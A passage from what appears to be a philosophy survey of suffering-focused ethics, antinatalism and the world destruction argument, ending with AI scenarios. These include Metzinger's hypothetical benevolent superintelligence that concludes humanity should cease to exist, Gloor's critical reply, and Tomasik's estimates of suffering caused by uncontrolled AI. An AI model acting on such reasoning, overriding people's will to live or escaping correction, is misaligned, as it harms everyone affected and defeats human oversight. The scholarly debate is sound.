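Häyry acknowledges that he added needs to avoid the world destruction argument and adjusted the theory to fit his own intuitions. He compares it with liberal public opinion, as he sees it, on nine contested questions. By his account, a version based only on suffering matches liberal opinion on three: the right to die, veganism and abortion. His own version matches, or nearly matches, it on three more: the right to live, the involuntary extinction of humans, and the involuntary extinction of other sentient species. Autonomy also supports his conclusions about abortion and the right to die,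 so it does more than answer Smart. Deferral is harder to justify independently to someone looking for guidance, because Häyry leaves conflicts between people's needs to be settled elsewhere, and those are the cases where we most want help from a moral theory.

The theory is still demanding. It includes a strong prima facie duty not to have children, although Häyry defers the final judgement because would-be parents have needs too. He isn't sure what to conclude about animals, but since they seem to want to survive, he thinks caution requires us not to make them extinct. He adds that what they do to one another without human interference may be none of our business. His position protects animals from the ruler's weapon, but people who want to reduce wild animal suffering will think it leaves too much of that suffering unaddressed.

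Häyry acknowledges that deferral is a side constraint, a limit on what one may do for the sake of good results, and that it takes him outside standard utilitarianism. He keeps the name because others have used it for utilitarian views with side constraints. On the usual definition, his suffering-focused view is only partly utilitarian.

### Good conduct without a master principle

In his 2019 paper, Knutsson defended negative utilitarianism by arguing that classical utilitarianism was no better. In a 2023 essay, he sets out his own moral view, which relies on neither theory. He holds that one should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well. He thinks these basics take us "pretty far" in real life, and he doubts that we need an overarching moral theory.

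One of his reasons concerns how people defend such theories. When told that their theory permits something monstrous, they answer that every moral theory has counterintuitive implications. The FAQ makes an argument of this kind, citing proofs that no coherent theory of population ethics can satisfy all our strong intuitions. Knutsson concludes instead that if all the existing theories are that bad, we needn't choose any of them.

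He also thinks that theories can corrupt people's judgement. Some people come to see the immoral act their theory recommends as desirable, rather than as a sign of a flaw in a promising theory. Others waver over plain moral questions because the consequences are hard to estimate. One example would be a negative utilitarian who condemned an attempt to end the world only after working out its chances of success.

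On Knutsson's view, Smart's ruler would not be behaving well by killing everyone, and no estimate of future suffering is needed to see this. Knutsson does not hold that the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering, so he cannot be accused of modifying that principle to escape the objection. In effect, he accepts Smart's argument, including the premise that the killing would be wrong, and rejects the principle without becoming a classical utilitarian.

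Knutsson gives up a method for settling hard cases. His two basics can conflict, for example when someone could prevent the torture of a great many people only by killing an innocent person, and they don't by themselves determine how much suffering would justify the killing. People also disagree about what good behaviour is. A moral theory is supposed to help with such disagreements, though Knutsson could reply that existing theories have mostly made the disagreements worse.

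Knutsson claims that the view has no implausible implications. One reader of excerpts from the essay disagreed, because Knutsson still believes that there are no positive experiences. Another reader replied that first impressions are a poor test of plausibility, citing past attitudes to slavery, and that Knutsson does think we should make people happier. Since Knutsson doesn't believe in positive experiences, he has to explain why killing everyone is wrong without appealing to lost happiness, for example by appealing to how the killer treats the victims.

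### Risks imposed without consent

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives a more definite account of what is wrong with such treatment. He draws on Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others. Anyone who wants to put a person at risk must be able to justify it to that person. The right can't be absolute, because then we could never drive a car. Knutsson doesn't rely on rights himself, but he agrees that greater benefits to others are not enough to justify imposing a risk of extreme suffering on someone who hasn't consented.

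In judging a risk, Knutsson considers how great the possible harm is, whether those exposed to it consent, who makes the decision and who benefits. An old hermit who goes swimming for pleasure risks only his own life. It is far worse to risk someone else's life to get rich. The kind of benefit also matters. Knutsson thinks it would be right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, but unjustifiable to put pedestrians at the same risk just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He calls a benefit "pure" if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and thinks risking great harm for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify.

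These considerations count heavily against any real attempt to end the world. One person or a small group would be gambling with everybody's lives without their consent, and the survivors of a failed attempt could suffer terribly. Unlike the practical replies, this objection still applies when the chance of success is high. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success would still be imposing a 10 per cent risk of failure on people who had refused it.

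If the weapon is certain to work, there is no such gamble, and the remaining harm is death itself. Knutsson says an involuntary extinction should be treated roughly like any other involuntary mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, but the end of the species is not a further evil in itself. The ruler therefore wrongs his victims as any mass killer would, by deciding for them that they will die. However, the point about pure benefits is a stronger objection to a ruler who replaces people with happier ones than to Smart's ruler.

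Appealing to consent is also a problem for people who want humanity to continue. Future people can't consent to being born, and some of them will have terrible lives. Knutsson sees something selfish in a group ensuring its own survival when this puts later people at greater risk. Not having a child, by contrast, hardly seems to put anyone at risk. A strict ban on exposing others to serious harm without their consent would therefore forbid both using the ruler's weapon and having children. That would leave only the kind of extinction that Benatar distinguishes from killing, in which people stop reproducing.

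Knutsson recommends limiting efforts to prevent extinction to measures, such as preventing great wars, that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale or at least don't increase it. He doesn't propose a strict ban. Hansson's "exemption problem" is the question of when one may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. A suffering-focused view with a rule about consent needs an answer, because it determines how terrible the future would have to be before the ruler could act without asking anyone.

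## The view that an empty world would be better

A person can think that Smart's ruler must not use his weapon and still think that the empty world it would leave is better than ours. Nearly all pro-extinctionists hold both views. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Most pro-extinctionists agree with everyone else that it gets worse with each death. They differ only in thinking that things become better after the last one. According to Torres, almost none of them have advocated omnicide, and many explicitly reject any method that would cause suffering, cut lives short or violate people's rights.

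"Better" needn't mean "good" here. Knutsson thinks that an empty world is the best possible one, but he wouldn't call it good.

### The German pessimists

According to Moynihan (2020), in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, the first person to recommend extinction purely to end suffering was probably Arthur Schopenhauer, in the early nineteenth century. Saint Augustine suggested around 1,600 years ago that people stop having children, but he wanted to hasten the Last Judgement and the eternal joy after it. Schopenhauer wanted to spare coming generations "the burden of existence", and he accepted that humanity would die out if everyone followed his advice. He thought animal suffering would vanish along with human consciousness because, as an idealist, he believed that nature depends on the minds that perceive it.

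Philipp Mainländer, a later German pessimist, also wanted everyone to refuse to have children, and he thought that some people might choose to end their own lives. Neither he nor Schopenhauer proposed killing anyone else.

Eduard von Hartmann, a disciple of Schopenhauer, thought this did not go far enough. Writing in 1869, he argued that if humans died out through chastity, another self-conscious species would eventually evolve and the misery would resume. Watkins later used the same possibility as an argument against destroying the world, but Hartmann took it as a reason to make the destruction complete. He also believed that there was life on other planets, most of it too unintelligent to do anything about its own suffering. Intelligent beings therefore had a duty to "cause the whole kosmos to disappear". He hoped that humanity would become more united and more disillusioned as civilisation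 advanced, and that some future discovery would supply the means, though he never explained how. He imagined the peoples of the earth making the decision together, which is very different from a ruler using a secret weapon, but the inhabitants of other planets would have had no say.

Moynihan objects that Hartmann confused getting rid of suffering with getting rid of sufferers, and instead recommends Pearce's plan to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Hartmann could have replied that existence is miserable whatever we do to it. They would then disagree about what technology can change, and Hartmann had little basis for claiming that it could not end suffering, since he expected science to find a way to abolish the universe.

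### Benatar's asymmetry

The best-known modern pro-extinctionist is the South African philosopher David Benatar. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. Part of his case is that our lives are much worse than we think. The other part would apply even to very good lives, and he restates it in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) as four claims:

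1. Pain is bad when somebody feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when somebody feels it.
3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if nobody is there to benefit.
4. When pleasure is absent, that is not bad, unless somebody misses out on it.

Suppose we compare a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
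| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar holds that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, but that existing has no corresponding advantage in pleasure, since someone who never exists doesn't miss it. Existing is therefore worse if a life contains any pain, however slight the pain and however great the pleasure. A life of bliss with one pinprick in it would still have been better not started, while a life with nothing bad in it would be neither better nor worse than never existing. This resembles the strong negative utilitarian's verdict on the near-paradise, although Benatar is talking about starting lives and the ruler would be ending them.

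Benatar argues that his asymmetry best explains several common beliefs. We think we have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones. It sounds odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not to avoid having one for the child's sake. People can regret, for a child's sake, that they brought it into a life of suffering, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that it was never born. We are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't grieve for the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

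Critics have attacked both the asymmetry and what Benatar infers from it. Thaddeus Metz accepts the belief about duties but explains it with the simpler principle that we may start a life only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this merely restates the belief and doesn't explain why we don't mourn the absent islanders. Metz also argues that we need to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains before calling it a harm. Benatar thinks the amounts are irrelevant once we accept his four claims. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, grants the asymmetry but denies that it implies that never existing is better.

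The fourth claim is probably the weakest. By "not bad" Benatar means "not worse than the pleasure would have been". A critic can agree that no one is harmed when a happy person fails to exist, and still think that a world with that happiness would have been better. Benatar's islanders don't settle this, because the only reason we don't grieve for them may be that there is nobody to feel sorry for.

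### Dying out and being killed

If Benatar is right, the ideal population is zero, and other things being equal it would be better to reach it sooner. He distinguishes a "killing-extinction", in which people die before they otherwise would, from a "dying-extinction", in which they live out their lives and don't have children. He favours a dying-extinction, because death is bad for the person who dies and killing somebody without proper justification is wrong.

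Even a dying-extinction would be unpleasant for the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Benatar considers whether people could have a few more children to make the decline gentler, a process he calls phased extinction. He thinks this might be justified if it reduced the total harm, or on a stricter view only if it reduced the harm by a lot, but he isn't sure it would do either. Every new person is harmed and may have children in turn. By his calculation, a couple who have three children, and whose descendants each have three, will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations.

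Several critics have argued that someone with Benatar's views should favour death as well. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett point out that death also brings an absence of pain, which is good, and an absence of pleasure, which they take to be not bad. Benatar answers that death deprives the person who would otherwise have gone on living. Some philosophers, following Epicurus, deny that death harms the dead. Benatar doesn't claim to have refuted them, but he notes that on their view killing harms nobody, which would be a problem for everyone, not only antinatalists.

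Christopher Belshaw asks why, if future pain is a reason not to start a life, it isn't also a reason to end one. Benatar answers that the two decisions call for different standards, because people who exist have an interest in continuing to exist, while possible people have no interest in starting. He thinks being born without a limb could make a life not worth starting, but not worth ending. The distinction is reasonable, and most people already draw something like it when they think about disability and abortion. But it only shows that a life must be worse to be worth ending than to be not worth starting. If our lives are as bad as Benatar thinks, they might meet that higher standard too.

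Benatar, who says he isn't a utilitarian, also objects that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when life has become worse than death. He makes both points in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, written after the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 cited antinatalism.

*The Philosophy to End All Philosophy* (2024), a post on the Blog of the APA introducing a book by Häyry and Amanda Sukenick, describes the best possible world as one where the cycle of sentience, "organic or otherwise", is broken. Häyry does not want to impose this on anyone either. In a passage that Humanize's *Bioethicist Pushes Human Extinction in Prestigious Journal* (2024) quotes, he writes that he "would not mourn the loss of any or all species" but opposes involuntary extinction, for wild animals as well as humans.

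### Mogensen's argument

Benatar starts from a claim that many people reject, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a form of lexical threshold negative utilitarianism from claims that many people accept. His version, which is about whole lives, holds that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes a population worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it.

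He needs two substantive premises:

- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- **The outweighing premise:** adding good lives to a population makes it worse overall if enough lives that aren't worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

He also needs three structural principles. Completeness means that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Separability means that people who exist in both populations, and are equally well off in both, make no difference to which is better.

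The first part of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose the torture premise is true of ten billion tortured lives. Now suppose, for contradiction, that one tortured life is at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2k slightly bad ones, three are at least as good as 3k, and so on, up to ten billion tortured lives being at least as good as ten billion times k slightly bad ones. This contradicts the premise, so by completeness one tortured life is worse than k slightly bad ones, for any k.

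Now take any existing population X and any group Y of people with excellent lives. By the outweighing premise, there is some number n of slightly bad lives that would make it worse to add Y along with them. Replacing those n lives with one tortured life makes things worse still. Writing ">" for "is morally better than", we get:

X > X + Y + n slightly bad lives > X + Y + 1 tortured life

By transitivity, X alone is better than X with Y and the tortured life. Since Y could be any number of people, no number of excellent lives makes up for a single tortured one. If the future will contain at least one tortured life, it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody else were born.

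To escape, one has to give up at least one of the five principles.

| Give up | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | A could be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Mogensen cannot take this seriously. |
| Separability | Whether it is good to create people could depend on the lives of ancient Egyptians. |
| Completeness | Little, but little is gained. Enough tortured lives together still outweigh any number of good ones. |
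| The torture premise | Either ten billion lives of agony are better than some vast number of lives barely not worth living, or the two cannot always be ranked. |
| The outweighing premise | Some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of slightly bad lives. |

Giving up completeness doesn't help much, although it looks attractive because many people already think that some outcomes can't be ranked. Without completeness, the argument proves only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs everything good. But Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. If that is right, one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough to reach ten billion. Refusing to rank tortured lives against slightly bad ones doesn't help much either. If enough future lives are tortured, it still follows that instantly ending all sentient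 life would not be worse than letting it continue.

This leaves two ways to avoid the conclusion. Classical utilitarians already reject the torture premise, because they think enough small harms add up to any large one. People who can't accept that might reject the outweighing premise instead. One theory that does so is lexical total utilitarianism. It scores each life separately on deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and on trivial pleasures and pains, then ranks populations by the deep goods first. A slightly bad life lacks only trivial goods, so no number of such lives can outweigh a deeply good one.

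Whether we accept the outweighing premise also affects how we judge the world as it is. Roughly ten thousand trillion ants and twenty billion chickens are alive at any time. If most animals have short lives that fall just short of being worth living, the premise implies that their combined suffering could easily outweigh all human happiness. Someone who rejects the premise can say that the best human lives matter more, however many ants there are.

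Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he considers its apparent support for extinction the greatest cost of accepting it. He points out that a defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad. He also stresses that his conclusion is about which populations are better, and doesn't by itself determine what we should do. We might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that are unrelated to how good populations are.

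Mogensen makes a similar distinction about Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. He thinks readers who sympathise with the citizens who leave are reacting to the wrong that the city does to the child, though they may seem to believe that nothing could compensate for her suffering. If the child suffered in a distant country, and rescuing her required destroying the city's happiness even though it didn't depend on her suffering, he would no longer feel that the happiness must be destroyed.

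### Crisp's asteroid

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, argues more directly for the view that Mogensen hesitates to accept. Crisp (2021) made the case in the *New Statesman*, in *Would extinction be so bad?*, and he develops it in *Pessimism about the Future*. He imagines an asteroid that will instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from ever evolving again. Optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good, and agnostics think we can't tell. Crisp claims only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, not that it is right.

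If the asteroid misses, the future will contain billions of hours of agony. Judgements about such large quantities are unreliable, so Crisp asks about a single hour of torture by electric shock. He finds it as reasonable to say that no amount of pleasure could outweigh that hour as to say that some amount could. He still finds it reasonable to say that nothing could outweigh the hour when friendship, knowledge, achievement and art are counted along with pleasure. Since the future will contain many such hours, it is also reasonable to think that the asteroid hitting would be a good thing.

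Ord's objection to thresholds applies here too, because a series of tiny steps leads from the pain of a hangnail to torture. Crisp replies that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference. This is a good answer to someone who asks exactly where the threshold is, but a weaker one to Ord, who objected that, wherever it is, some barely noticeable increase in pain must make things infinitely worse.

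Crisp also considers dividing the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered over an extremely long and happy life. Choosing death over that life seems a clear mistake, even if choosing death over a continuous hour of torture doesn't. He answers that people who find the scattered version acceptable may be thinking about how little one second matters and forgetting the sum. He adds that we can grasp much of what makes torture terrible, such as the dread of the next few minutes, only by imagining a longer stretch of it. The second answer is more convincing, but it suggests that the scattered seconds are less bad, as the objector thought.

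Most of us have never been tortured, and Crisp suspects that people who have would be more likely to agree with the pessimist, though he admits that this is untested. Survivors' judgments may also be unreliable, because pain is hard to remember. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, reported in 1844 that a few hours after an attack she could imagine the sensation no better than a healthy person could. The difficulty of imagining severe pain is a reason to distrust confident optimism. But we may be equally bad at imagining the greatest joys, and Crisp allows in a note that some experience might be so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering. He finds that less plausible, but grants that an optimist who relied on it would be just as reasonable as the pessimist. He is therefore arguing only that pessimism should not be dismissed, which an optimist can accept.

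Crisp then asks whether someone who could deflect the asteroid should do so. A pessimistic act utilitarian must let it hit. For people who are reluctant to accept this, Crisp offers another case, in which they can prevent a new world from coming into existence. It would contain billions of excellent lives and billions of lives of excruciating suffering. Anyone who would prevent that world but save this one may simply be biased towards the status quo. That conclusion seems hasty, because this world has people who want to live and the new one doesn't yet.

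Crisp thinks that even people who believe in special duties to their families could reasonably let the asteroid hit, because such duties can require sacrifices when strangers face extreme harm. He also quotes Bernard Williams, who wrote that if we really took in the world's suffering and let it guide us, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". Williams was a critic of impartial morality, and his remark is at least as much a warning about that morality as a recommendation. Crisp also says it is not unreasonable to think we should try to end life elsewhere in the universe, though he repeats that he isn't advocating this.

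### Efilism and the Gaia Liberation Front

Efilists do not accept the restraint that Benatar and Häyry insist on. Antinatalists typically object to having children, but efilists want all sentient life to end. Their name comes from "life" spelled backwards. According to Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025), the movement appeared online in the late 2000s and remains there, centred on a few influencers. Huertas Garcia (2026) names Gary Mosher, who goes by "Inmendham", as one of its main representatives. The Intercept's *What is "Efilism"* (2025) reports that the efilist Reddit group described DNA and the suffering of conscious beings as "the greatest problem in the universe".

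Supporters of efilism write on the Efilism Wiki that every sentient system has "no sound reason to exist" and is liable to catastrophic error. The second claim implies that something terrible could always happen, even in a happy world, and they extend it to possible forms of life without DNA. But a risk of catastrophe is a reason to prefer an empty world only if nothing good makes the risk worth taking. The efilists' case therefore depends mostly on their first claim, which a classical utilitarian will reject.

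Efilists often discuss a "big red button" that would erase the world. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that they would press it without hesitation, connects their view with negative utilitarianism, and estimates that there may be a few hundred of them. Häyry sees no duty to press the button if humankind accepts its own existence, but efilists give that acceptance no weight.

Pressing an imaginary button is still different from supporting violence. Pozzoli notes that the Reddit group had rules against violent speech, though he suspects they were partly meant to satisfy the platform. He also notes that several prominent efilists have excused or called for violence. He distinguishes efilism from promortalism, whose adherents may approve of suicide but oppose harming others. In practice people use the two words loosely, and the Palm Springs bomber used them interchangeably.

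The Gaia Liberation Front wants to end humanity for a different reason. Torres reports that it regards our species as a "cancer" on the biosphere and urges a few radicals to exterminate everyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement shares the concern for ecosystems but asks people only to stop having children. Neither group is trying to minimise suffering. A planet without humans would still be full of wild animals, which is what the Gaia Liberation Front wants but an efilist would consider a failure. Huertas Garcia tries to combine ecology and efilism in a pessimistic movement he calls "abiolism", but a movement that wants to protect nature and one that wants to end sentient life can agree on little beyond human extinction.

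### From "better" to "may"

The step from "an empty world would be better" to "someone may bring it about" requires the consequentialist principle that producing the best outcome is always justified. Benatar rejects that principle, so he can accept the first claim and deny the second without contradiction.

Strict consequentialists accept a close connection between better outcomes and right choices. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, shows that, given this connection, an antinatalist who thinks extinction is the better outcome must call choosing extinction obligatory and choosing survival wrong. This holds even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

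The consequentialist can try to accept extinction by childlessness but reject killing everyone, by arguing that premature death is itself a great evil and counts in judging the outcome. This works only if the killing doesn't prevent too many births. Suppose ten billion people are alive and 10^28 more would otherwise be born, as in the estimate that Mogensen cites. Killing everyone would then prevent a billion billion births for each person killed. If every birth is a serious harm, as Benatar believes, a premature death would have to be more than a billion billion times worse than a birth for the killing to be wrong. A death wouldn't have to be so much worse if humanity would soon have died out anyway, but then the consequentialist's verdict on killing everyone depends on a population forecast.

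Relaxing the theory doesn't help much. Some consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is good enough, even if it isn't the best. They can deny a duty to end the world, but they can hardly say that ending it would be wrong, since no other act would have a better outcome. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and these would presumably include a rule against killing everyone. They can therefore condemn the killing, but only by giving up the principle that the act with the best outcome is always right.

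A consequentialist could also weaken the evaluative claim and say that the empty world and ours can't be ranked, as Mogensen's argument allows once we drop completeness. Ending the world would then not be required. But it would not be worse than letting the world continue, so this view too seems to permit it. A strict consequentialist who thinks an empty world would be better can oppose ending this one only for practical reasons, such as the likelihood of failure, and those reasons don't apply in Smart's example.

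People who aren't consequentialists can separate the two claims, but a rule against killing doesn't settle whether they should deflect Crisp's asteroid. Someone with Benatar's views has a reason to deflect it, because death would seriously harm the people now alive, but no reason to do so for the sake of later generations. They might regret that saving the living would allow more people to be born.

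## Whether an AI that ended humanity would serve the aim of reducing suffering

Crisp's asteroid would destroy all sentient life. An artificial intelligence (AI) that ended humanity would still exist afterwards, so its effect on suffering would also depend on what it did next, and therefore on its goals. It might end human life out of compassion, like Smart's world-exploder, or it might kill people because they were in the way of another goal.

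### Metzinger's compassionate machine

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines the compassionate kind of AI, a superintelligence that far surpasses humans in all forms of thinking, including moral thinking. Its makers have given it good values. It is altruistic and respects human interests, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It then reasons as follows.

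1. One of our highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings, and the system respects this.
2. It studies humans and other animals and finds that they suffer much more often than they realise, because evolution has made them deceive themselves. Almost none of them achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
3. It finds that suffering isn't a mirror image of happiness. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a loss of control over oneself. People dimly recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
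4. It infers that we have an even higher value that we aren't aware of, which is to minimise suffering. In its current environment, it should therefore minimise suffering and frustrated preferences instead of maximising happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. Humans can't see this because of their "existence bias", a craving to go on existing that evolution has built into them.
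7. The system decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger ends the story without describing the benevolent act. He points out that antinatalists don't generally want to kill anyone, and he later imagines the system gently trying to persuade people to bring biological life to a peaceful end. He predicts that humans would immediately declare war on it, but doesn't say how it would respond.

Metzinger offers the story as a thought experiment, "not a prediction", and attaches no probability to it. People usually worry that a machine will have goals that conflict with ours, or will pursue our goals in ways we didn't foresee. He wants to show that a machine with neither fault could still conclude that there should be no more of us.

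Steps 2 and 3 are separate reasons for that conclusion. If almost every life contains more bad than good and always will, a classical utilitarian would also want no more such lives, so the conclusion doesn't depend on suffering being especially urgent. If most lives are good, urgency alone doesn't establish step 4. It might justify giving suffering extra weight, as weak negative utilitarians do, while still counting happiness. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

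He also accepts that step 2 may be false, or that we could make it false. In his "Scenario 2", meditation, new drugs or brain technology give people lives with a positive balance, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He objects that wild animals would still suffer even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", and that even a superintelligence probably couldn't free them. But they would also go on suffering if humans died out, so this is no reason to prefer the antinatalist scenario unless the superintelligence also eliminates the animals.

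Step 5 is only about future beings, so it gives the machine no reason to kill people who already exist and want to go on living. It also has the same weakness as Benatar's asymmetry, since someone who never exists has no interests that non-existence could serve.

### Gloor's reply

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees many reasons to prioritize suffering and thinks the idea of existence bias has a lot of merit. But he objects that a view based only on how experiences feel leaves out people's life goals and the meaning they find in them. For example, a man in poor health who wants to finish his book need not be mistaken about how much pain he is in.

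Gloor mainly objects that Metzinger hasn't told us enough about the machine for us to know what it would conclude. Before it could do any ethics, its makers would have to specify what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", and people use these words vaguely and in different senses. Gloor borrows a comparison from Tomasik, who says that expecting AI to solve ethics for us is like expecting mathematics to do it, because the result depends on what we put in.

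The makers could try to train the machine on examples instead of defining the words, but they would still have to choose and label the examples and decide what it should infer from them. Suppose a woman in chronic pain chooses every day to go on living. If the machine infers people's values from their choices, it will conclude that she values her life more than relief, and this method could never reveal that she is biased. If it instead estimates what she would want if she were better informed and more consistent, it may find a bias. But it could make her consistent by discounting either her wish to live or her wish to be free of pain, and Gloor thinks there is no uniquely correct way to resolve such conflicts.

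So the machine could reach Metzinger's conclusion only if its makers' instructions allowed it to adopt a view that most people vehemently reject. Gloor thinks we might accept this if the machine could eventually persuade us, by argument and without trickery, that its conclusion followed from what we care about on reflection. If it couldn't, we would have to decide whether to trust the instructions or our own belief that the outcome is unacceptable. Someone who trusted their own belief could say that the machine had only carried out a decision its makers made for everyone else, rather than discovering what humans value.

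Gloor doesn't think we should always trust our present beliefs, because we may have serious moral blind spots, as people in the past did. But if no moral facts determine the direction of moral progress, open-ended inquiry could lead to "progress" that has nothing to do with what we now mean by ethics. He takes Metzinger to be asking whether we would let a machine treat our preference for existence as a possible bias, or would rule that out from the start.

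Metzinger could answer that the test of persuasion is unfair, because people with a strong enough bias would reject even a sound argument. That is possible, but then they couldn't tell a sound argument they can't accept from a bad one. This answer is also harder for Metzinger to give because he holds that moral sentences are neither true nor false and that the machine is only trying to make our existing intuitions consistent. The wish to live is surely one of those intuitions. If there are no moral facts for it to conflict with, the best reason to call it a bias would be that people would give it up on reflection, and Gloor's test is meant to find out whether they would.

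Gloor also describes the kind of AI project that he thinks people concerned about suffering should support. It would help everyone to understand their own goals better and then carry out a compromise that gave each of them nearly everything they wanted. He gives three criteria for it:

- **Cooperation:** as many people as possible should support the plan. This "most probably rules out universal anti-natalism", but it allows Scenario 2 if the details appeal to people with very different values.
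- **Comparatively little suffering:** the standard is what would otherwise be likely to happen, not perfection. If some people's utopia includes rock climbing, with sore muscles and moments of fear, Gloor thinks it would be very uncooperative to object.
- **Safeguards:** a small mistake shouldn't lead to a future much worse than if nobody had aimed for an excellent one. For people who want to reduce suffering, he suspects that most of the benefit may come from this.

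### Machines that are indifferent to us

Other writers worry more about an AI that doesn't care about us at all. The usual example is a "paperclip maximiser", whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills everyone in the process. It could seem to serve the aim of negative utilitarians by accident, since it would end suffering on Earth and on any inhabited planet it mined.

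Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that an AI that ended humanity would reduce suffering. A system intelligent enough to defeat humanity would aim to do science as well as make paperclips. It might experiment on sentient creatures or simulate them in detail, and it would need many intelligent robots to design and run its factories and mines. Some of these beings might suffer. A system without general intelligence would do none of this, but he finds it hard to see how such a system could cause human extinction.

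Knutsson applies this to the world destruction argument. He says that extinction by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability in a wide range of areas, "differs crucially" from other kinds. It is more likely to replace humans with a far larger number of sentient beings beyond Earth, because an AGI might expand to get resources for whatever goals it has. The risk of an astronomical increase in suffering suggests to him that using AGI to kill everyone will never be the best option for a negative utilitarian.

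Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering. In it, he expects most AGIs to colonise space and spread suffering through the galaxy, "just like most human-controlled future civilizations would". He still thinks that people who want to reduce suffering should never support catastrophes of any kind.

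His remark about human-controlled civilisations complicates the comparison, because for a negative utilitarian, a galaxy full of an AI's suffering workers is much worse than an empty one but may be no worse than a galaxy full of our descendants' simulations. Tomasik tried to compare the two in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), using what he called "made-up estimates", in arbitrary units, of the suffering that a typical uncontrolled AI and an AI inspired by human values would each cause.

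| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker robots, and parts of the AI's own programs that can suffer | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | not listed |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | not listed | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake, such as violent games | not listed | 100 |
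| Sadists with computing power | not listed | 15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe bigger | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | −50 |
| **Sum** | **210** | **228.2** |

Tomasik expects humans to be kinder than an uncontrolled AI when they experiment, but also to create more minds like their own and occasionally to enjoy cruelty. The difference of 18 between the sums is smaller than most of the guesses behind them. Without the speculative row about enlarging the universe, the sums are 110 for the uncontrolled AI and 158 for humans. If the uncontrolled AI has a goal it could serve by shrinking the universe, such as eliminating cancer, Tomasik would replace its 100 in that row with perhaps −50, which lowers its sum to 60.

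These figures slightly favour the uncontrolled AI, but Tomasik doesn't rely on them. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he gives a 52 per cent probability that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Pablo Stafforini puts the probability at 5 per cent in *My beliefs, updated*, his own version of the list, where he asks what he would believe after another ten years of thought. Since two people who have considered the question differ this much, nobody should base an irreversible act on either answer.

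Tomasik also considers attempts that almost succeed in giving an AI human values. Suppose its designers want it to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, but it saves computing power by simulating them imperfectly, and they go mad. An AI with random goals would have no reason to simulate people, and if humans were still in control, they would notice the problem and fix it. He therefore thinks the danger may be greatest when the AI's goals are close to human values but nobody can correct it. A person who tried to build Metzinger's compassionate machine and got it slightly wrong could create such an AI.

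The risk of uncontrolled AI also weakens one argument for human survival, that we should settle space before less compassionate aliens do. Tomasik supposes that humane settlement would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens. If humans were sure to stay in control, settling first would reduce suffering if the chance of aliens coming later was above 50 per cent. If there is an even chance that a rogue AI or some other uncompassionate force takes over and does as much harm as the aliens would, our settlement is expected to cause three quarters as much suffering as theirs, so the chance of aliens coming has to be above 75 per cent.

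### What the argument assumes about goals and sentience

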